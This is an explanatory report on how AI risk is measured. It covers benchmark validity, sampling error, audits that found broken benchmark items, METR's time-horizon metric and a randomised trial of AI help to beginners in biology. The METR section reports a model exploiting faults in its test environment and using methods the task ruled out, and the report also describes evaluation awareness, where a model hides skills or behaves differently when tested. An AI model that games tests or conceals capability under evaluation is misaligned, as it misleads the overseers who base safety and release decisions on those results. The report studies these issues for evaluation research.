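# Scientific metrics for AI risk, and whether a body like the IPCC could assess AI evaluations

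## What a risk metric measures and what makes it sound

A risk metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a number meant to track the likelihood or severity of harm from an AI system. Most risk metrics are based on evaluations, which are planned tests of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects its users. Companies evaluate their models before release, and so do government-backed national AI institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems.

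Decisions depend on these results. A developer may set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says it will add safeguards or stop, and then use test scores to judge whether a new model has reached it. Governments may want an assessment body, a standing group of experts that reviews existing evidence and normally does no original research, to work out what conclusions the scores support together. Such a body would probably need confidence language, meaning fixed terms such as "likely" or "high confidence" that are each defined by a stated probability or grade of evidence. These uses all require scores that are relevant to harm.

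### From capability to harm

People discussing dangerous AI often conflate four quantities: capability (what a model can do), tendency (what it does unprompted), exposure (who uses it and where) and harm (the damage that results). In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinctions, separating a system's capabilities (such as mathematical reasoning) from its behaviours (such as reciting pieces of its training data) and its impacts (such as users feeling harmed).

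The same capability score can correspond to very different levels of risk. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network in 60 of 100 attempts, giving it a capability score of 60%. Its tendency to attempt break-ins without being asked could be near zero. Its users might be fifty vetted security engineers or fifty million anonymous people. Some of them could have broken in without help, so the risk also depends on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Real networks may also have better defences than the practice one.

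To get from the score to a risk, an analyst needs a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from an AI capability to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. A bare version for break-ins would be:

extra harm per year = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × D

N is the number of attempts in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the average damage per success. The subscript 1 means the world with the model, and 0 the world without it. If there are 1,000 attempts a year in both worlds and the model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, it adds ten break-ins a year. With 10 attempts a year, it adds one per decade. The benchmark can help estimate p₁ at most, and only if the practice network resembles real ones.

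Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give misinformation as an example of a risk in which each step calls for a different kind of study. Researchers can check the accuracy of a model's statements from its output alone, but they need experiments with human subjects to learn whether people believe the false ones, and studies of the wider systems through which people pass them on to learn how far they spread. A survey they cite found that, by December 2023, few evaluations of generative AI went beyond the output. Fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered broader context.

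### Defining the concept before measuring it

Much of the difficulty comes from abstract terms such as "reasoning", "bias" and "safety", because people disagree about what they mean. Social scientists have the same problem with "democracy" and "ideology", and Wallach and colleagues borrow their solution, a framework with four levels. The first level is the background concept, the broad set of meanings people attach to a term. Evaluators narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the term to things one can observe. From this definition they build measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, which they use to produce measurements. They then question the validity of each level.

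Suppose the concept is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators choose the groups, learn from the research literature that demeaning text often equates people with animals, objects or diseases, and decide to count each such comparison. Without reading any code, a member of one of the groups can then object that the count leaves out slurs. If the evaluators had gone straight to a classifier, the choice of what to count would have been in the software, where few outsiders could find it.

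AI researchers often build an instrument before defining precisely what it should measure, according to Wallach and colleagues, and benchmarks with the same label end up with different targets. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is meant to test problem-solving, while FrontierMath, a much harder set, is meant to test AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. Similarly, evaluators measuring how often a model recites its training data must decide whether a copied run of 30 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) counts or only one of 50, and whether a translation counts. Each decision changes the rate they report, which matters in copyright and privacy disputes.

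The paper argues for its framework but doesn't test whether using it helps evaluators design tests that predict harm better. It responds to the objection that current tests are flawed but more or less work by arguing that this is no longer good enough for systems in wide use. It also acknowledges that adopting the framework would take a lot of effort. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) have since built two AI tools that draft the explicit definition, along with a worksheet for checking the draft, described in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*.

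### Five properties of a sound measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A reasoning benchmark that accepts answers only in a rigid data format also tests whether the model can follow that format, so a model that reasons well but formats badly scores low. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed had format requirements that can themselves be challenging.

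Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Small changes in wording can also affect scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2026), cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. Reliability does not guarantee validity, because a benchmark with wrong answers in its key can give the same misleading score every time.

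A risk estimate is well calibrated when it matches what happens. If evaluators estimate that 2% of requests for help with fraud will get past a chatbot's safeguards, about 2% should do so in actual use. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to recalibrate their tests against such data from deployment. In their example, a benchmark shows that a model writes working code, but monitoring after release shows that users often misunderstand and misapply it, so the evaluators add a test of legibility.

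Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts something outside the test. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a model's results on those problems would not predict its performance on larger numbers, which language models struggle with. A risk metric would need to predict misuse, accidents or injury, and data on these are much harder to get than data on arithmetic.

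Two scores are comparable when they refer to the same quantity. Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, argue that evaluators must specify the concept, the contexts of interest and the metrics before anyone can compare results meaningfully. Testing conditions also affect comparability. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's documentation page from the research organisation Epoch AI, each model gets up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem and a tool for running Python code. A company that gave its own model ten times as many tokens would in effect be running a different test under the same name. Pooling many such figures produces heterogeneity, which is variation between study results beyond what chance would produce.

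### How far existing benchmarks meet the standard

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded how the paper defined what it was meant to measure, where the tasks came from, how the scoring worked and what evidence supported the claims.

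Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused at least some items from earlier benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

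The review's own coding has a reliability problem. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many tests of dangerous capabilities. Finally, it counts good and bad practices, but a benchmark published without statistical analysis may still measure what it should.

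*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, examined scores instead of papers, using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. It applied a principle from psychology that two tests of the same trait should rank people in a similar order, and tests of different traits should agree less. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly about which models did best. Capability benchmarks for "reasoning" and "knowledge" often agreed as strongly across the two labels as within each. In some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared subject.

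Developers report accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, as a measure of bias. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy matches their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their ranking on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score in recent commercial releases, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

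Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad, because they may measure different but legitimate senses of "bias". Kearns shows that the usual statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores tend to recover one dominant factor that is largely a proxy for model size, and proposes a method that accounts for size separately. Earlier work that Desai and colleagues cite found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Scores on those benchmarks would rise with model size even if the models were no safer.

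### Sampling error

Even a valid test uses a limited number of questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 correctly. If the questions are a random draw from a large pool of possible ones, the standard error of the score, roughly its typical distance from the score on the whole pool, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 72% to 88%. If a second model scores 86% on a separate draw of 100 questions, its standard error is about 3.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(4² + 3.5²), or about 5.3 points. The 95% interval for the six-point gap runs from about −4 to +16 points. It includes zero, so the results do not show which model is better. A six-point gap would need about 300 questions per model to be statistically significant at the usual 95%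 level.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing language-model scores in this way, and also shows where the simple formula misleads. Many benchmarks draw their questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so the questions are not independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 clusters, and Miller calculates that allowing for the clusters raises its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If a model gets every question in a cluster right or every one wrong, each cluster counts as a single question. If the 100 questions above came as ten such clusters, the standard error would be nearly 13 points instead of 4.

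Repeated runs reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from which questions the evaluators happened to draw. In one of Miller's examples, where questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking it four times cuts the variance by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. An analyst who treats ten runs of 100 questions as a test with 1,000 questions will therefore report far too narrow a confidence interval.

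Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question removes some of the noise without extra testing. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error of the six-point gap above would fall from 5.3 to about 3.8 points, which is still too large to distinguish 80% from 86%.

### When the test conditions or the questions are at fault

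Standard errors don't account for mistakes that a larger sample would repeat. One source of such mistakes is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and computing time, and when it is weak, the model looks less capable than it is. In a safety test, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from answers the models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to. Much of elicitation happens in the test harness, the software around a model during a test, which includes its tools, memory and limits on attempts. Changing the harness alone can change a score substantially.

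Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might act more cautiously than it would in use, or hide a skill. This most affects tests of how a model tends to behave, because they rely on behaviour in the test being representative of behaviour elsewhere.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their answers during training, so its score partly reflects memory. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Scores may also level off because the remaining questions are faulty. Partly because benchmarks saturate, some evaluators prefer the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

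That was the suspicion behind OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the automated tests used to grade it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took 138 problems that one of its earlier models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. It judged 59.4% of the 138 materially flawed. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem statement, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

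The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, a group with a high proportion of failures. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, a ceiling the leading models had almost reached.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce reference fixes or details of problem statements from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the problem statement didn't mention, yet the model's written reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

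OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, but withdrew that recommendation within the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated pipeline with a human check found 27.4% of the tasks broken, software engineers found 34.1%, and the company settled on an estimate of about 30%. If that is right, about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least ten points of the 80.3% score came from broken ones. Some of those points probably came from tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI uses coding scores in its decisions about safety and release, so these errors could affect those decisions as well as model rankings.

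FrontierMath had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, bringing the share with errors to 42%. The errors affected 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch discloses.

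Experts had vetted both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified before release, and three engineers had independently reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem. The errors surfaced only when someone later examined the failures one by one. Most benchmarks have not been re-examined this way, and their error rates are unknown.

### A checklist

These questions apply to any number that someone offers as a measure of AI risk:

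- Does it measure capability, tendency, exposure or harm, and do the conclusions drawn from it stay with that quantity?
- Have the evaluators defined the concept explicitly, and is there evidence that the test captures it and little else?
- Do they report uncertainty, with allowance for clusters and repeated runs?
- Has anyone independent checked the questions and the scoring, and looked for contamination?
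- How hard did the evaluators try to elicit the model's best performance, and did every system in the comparison have the same tools, time and attempts?
- Can the test still separate the systems it is meant to compare?
- Could the model have recognised the test?
- Has anyone compared the scores with events outside the test?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body through which scientists assess published climate research for the world's governments. It is the usual model in proposals for an AI assessment body.

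## Length of task as a measure: METR's time horizon

Climate scientists can report many of their findings in one unit, degrees of warming. The closest thing AI evaluation has to a common unit is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues designed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to outlast individual benchmarks, so that people could compare old models with much newer ones. GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

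The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, though readers often take it for the time the system can work on its own. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person. The even chance is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

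### From tasks to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. Seven more, each rated at eight hours, came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, because the earliest models could do almost nothing in HCAST. In one of these, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. All the tasks are self-contained, and software scores the results.

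To time the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. They acknowledge that this probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 tasks without a measured time, they used researchers' estimates. On RE-Bench, everyone instead gets eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

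Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. To these results it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t the task's length in human time, and h and β two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model by finding the values that make its passes and failures most probable. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

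horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Some tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. To compute confidence intervals, it resamples families, tasks and runs thousands of times and refits the curve each time. This accounts for clustering in the data, unlike a simple standard error.

### What the success rate does to the headline

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model of late 2025, METR published horizons on the original suite of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. At p = 0.8 the term 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so:

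27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.585), or about two thirds. The odds are even at 4 hours 49 minutes, so they are 2 to 3 (a 40% chance) at 9 hours 38 minutes and 3 to 2 (60%) at about 2 hours 24 minutes. The same curve gives very different headlines:

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
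|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

Only the 50% and 80% values are METR's. The rest are calculated from the formula, and the extremes are unreliable. No task in the suite is as long as 52 hours. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

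Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% divides the horizon by 10.7, or about 3.4 doublings. That equals about two years of progress if horizons double every seven months. The growth rate is less sensitive to the choice of success rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%.

They also found that 80% horizons were only four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a much smaller gap than Claude Opus 4.5's. The shape of the curve may explain some of the difference. A logistic curve that fits the long tasks predicts almost no failures on very short ones, so a few careless failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a March review of its modelling, METR (2026) counted every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its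 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It dropped 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and re-estimated 14 models. METR (2026) published both sets of results, in minutes at 50% success:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) |
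|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170–729) |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, and its corrected time horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

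The speed of growth depends on where the series starts and which suite supplies the data:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Small differences in doubling time have large effects on forecasts. A working month is about 167 hours, which is five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes. Five doublings would take 2.7 years at the slowest rate in the table and 1.2 years at the fastest.

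More recent accounts put the doubling time near four months, close to the 131-day fit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the four-month figure to the original plot, although that plot's main fit was seven months. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also uses a doubling figure, so it matters how many separate measurements there are. There is in effect only one, so the estimates can't be pooled as if they came from separate studies. The new suite kept 155 of the old tasks, the fit since 2019 takes its earliest models from the old suite, and every model in the fit since 2024 is also in the fits since 2023 and 2019.

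Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect this figure is too short, because the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take people who are new to the code.

The fitted trend since 2023 became 20% faster partly because the new tasks lowered time-horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

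In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, the starting point of the fit since 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so the first few doublings after it may have been relatively easy.

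Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check does not establish whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

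### Where the suite runs out

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. In its March review, METR compared such estimates with the times people later took, and found that 80% were within a factor of four. When estimates are this noisy, the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length someone overestimated, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too high.

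The review shows how much this and other choices affect the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose published horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. A rough adjustment for noise in the task lengths gives 7 hours 38 minutes, and making both changes gives 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against relying on the adjusted values, but using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice from the start.

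METR also found a mistake in its own code, a term that penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too flat. When METR removed the effect on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The January table above predates this correction.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, exposed a larger problem. In some runs the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR (2026) detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The horizon depends on what one does with those runs:

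| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. Counting the runs with cheating as failures may hide that the model can solve the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with tasks it avoided solving. Discarding them leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. At the time of the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that cheating did not meaningfully affect their results.

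METR considers none of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the developer of the model it was testing. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

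### Criticisms and METR's replies

One common objection is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) responded by applying a version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Those in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. These results support the trend, but they also mean that no single horizon describes a model, so a quoted horizon needs to specify the field.

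*Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic and objects to its 50% success threshold, pointing out that improvement looks much more modest at 80%. METR agrees that people can't safely delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. It keeps the 50% threshold because measuring performance at higher ones takes many more tasks, and because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar that it expects the same trend at higher rates. That expectation is reasonable, but METR can't yet test it.

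Critics also doubt that the results carry over to real work, and METR's own research supports this criticism more than any other. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. Models improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks, which is METR's main reply, but even that half is less messy than most research.

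Real work also depends on knowing the project. METR took five real issues from its own code and gave them to three AI models and to outside contractors. On this small sample, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. No model completed it in 30 runs. The models' results fitted the curve only when METR used the contractors' times. If those ratios held more widely, a model with an eight-hour horizon could do tasks that take an insider roughly 30 to 90 minutes.

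Passing an automated test is also easier than producing work that people will accept. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI agents' solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Naam extends the argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He says horizons on real research work are far shorter than those on METR's chart, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. That growth figure covers only four months at one company, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. But his figures come from actual work, while METR's come from tasks designed to imitate it.

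METR has since moved towards such work. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

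### How sound the measure is

METR defines the time horizon explicitly, and its uncertainty estimates account for related tasks. It also publishes its code and results, which allowed outsiders to rework the analysis. Keeping most of the tasks private limits contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

The evidence for its construct validity is mixed. On the original suite, the time humans took accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success, which strongly supports using it as a measure of difficulty. But on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow hours of work. The METR author who reports this says he still doesn't know why.

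Comparisons between models also depend on elicitation. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made few changes for the others. When METR changed its test software in January, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Those shifts are well within the published intervals but larger than many of the gaps between rival models. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, which raises a concern about evaluation awareness.

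The suite can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. METR (2026) described the enlarged version as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, the month after the suite was released. The metric is therefore more reliable for tracking growth over several years than for measuring the newest models, which are the ones developers and governments have to make decisions about.

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would measure only capability. Kwa and colleagues note that their tasks may differ systematically from those that matter in risk models, and the suite does not measure how often a model would attempt something harmful or who would be using it. Faster AI research is the risk closest to what the suite tests, but even there it is hard to convert a horizon into an estimate of how much AI speeds up the work. METR wrote in a January note that analysts would need to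 record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing the rest by hand. Doubling the horizon would not double the share of work that AI does, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix.

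## Measuring help given to people: a randomised trial in biology

A time horizon describes what a model can do alone. People who want to misuse a model have to get useful help from it and then do the rest themselves, so uplift is closer to harm than capability is. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. A trial estimates both p₁ and p₀ from the earlier formula for extra break-ins, which are the success rates with and without the model. Trials have to use harmless tasks and willing participants, but they come closer to measuring harm than any other design in use.

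*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI assistance carried out in a physical laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 to test whether large language models help beginners with viral reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Biological misuse is one of the dangers for which developers set capability thresholds.

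### How the trial worked

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together model the procedure. The instructions stated a goal for each task but gave no method.

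The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet group, the team blocked all AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial ended but before unblinding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

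### What nine successes can show

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference and its approximate 95% interval are:

difference = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

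interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −8.8 to +6.1 points

This simple formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Using a method better suited to small counts, Hong and colleagues got an interval of −9.9 to +6.9 points. Among 1,000 similar beginners, AI access could therefore lead to anywhere from 99 fewer successes to 69 more. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

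The two intervals rule out different effects:

| Possible effect of AI access | Difference in points | Ratio | Compatible with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves success (6.6% to 3.3%) | −3.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Doubles success (6.6% to 13.2%) | +6.6 | 2.0 | Yes, barely |
| Triples success (6.6% to 19.7%) | +13.2 | 3.0 | No |
| Forecasters' expectation (12.0% to 27.0%) | +15.0 | 2.25 | As a ratio only |
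| Designers' assumption (18.8% to 40.4%) | +21.6 | 2.15 | As a ratio only |

The forecasters the team surveyed were subject experts and people with a strong record of prediction. Like the designers, they expected AI to roughly double the success rate, and the trial can't exclude that. They were clearly wrong about how hard the tasks were for beginners with only the internet. A low success rate without AI limits how many extra successes a doubling can produce.

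Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had low statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists). With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 (17%) for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for 90% power, but they calculate that it had about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them.

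A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for 90% power in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

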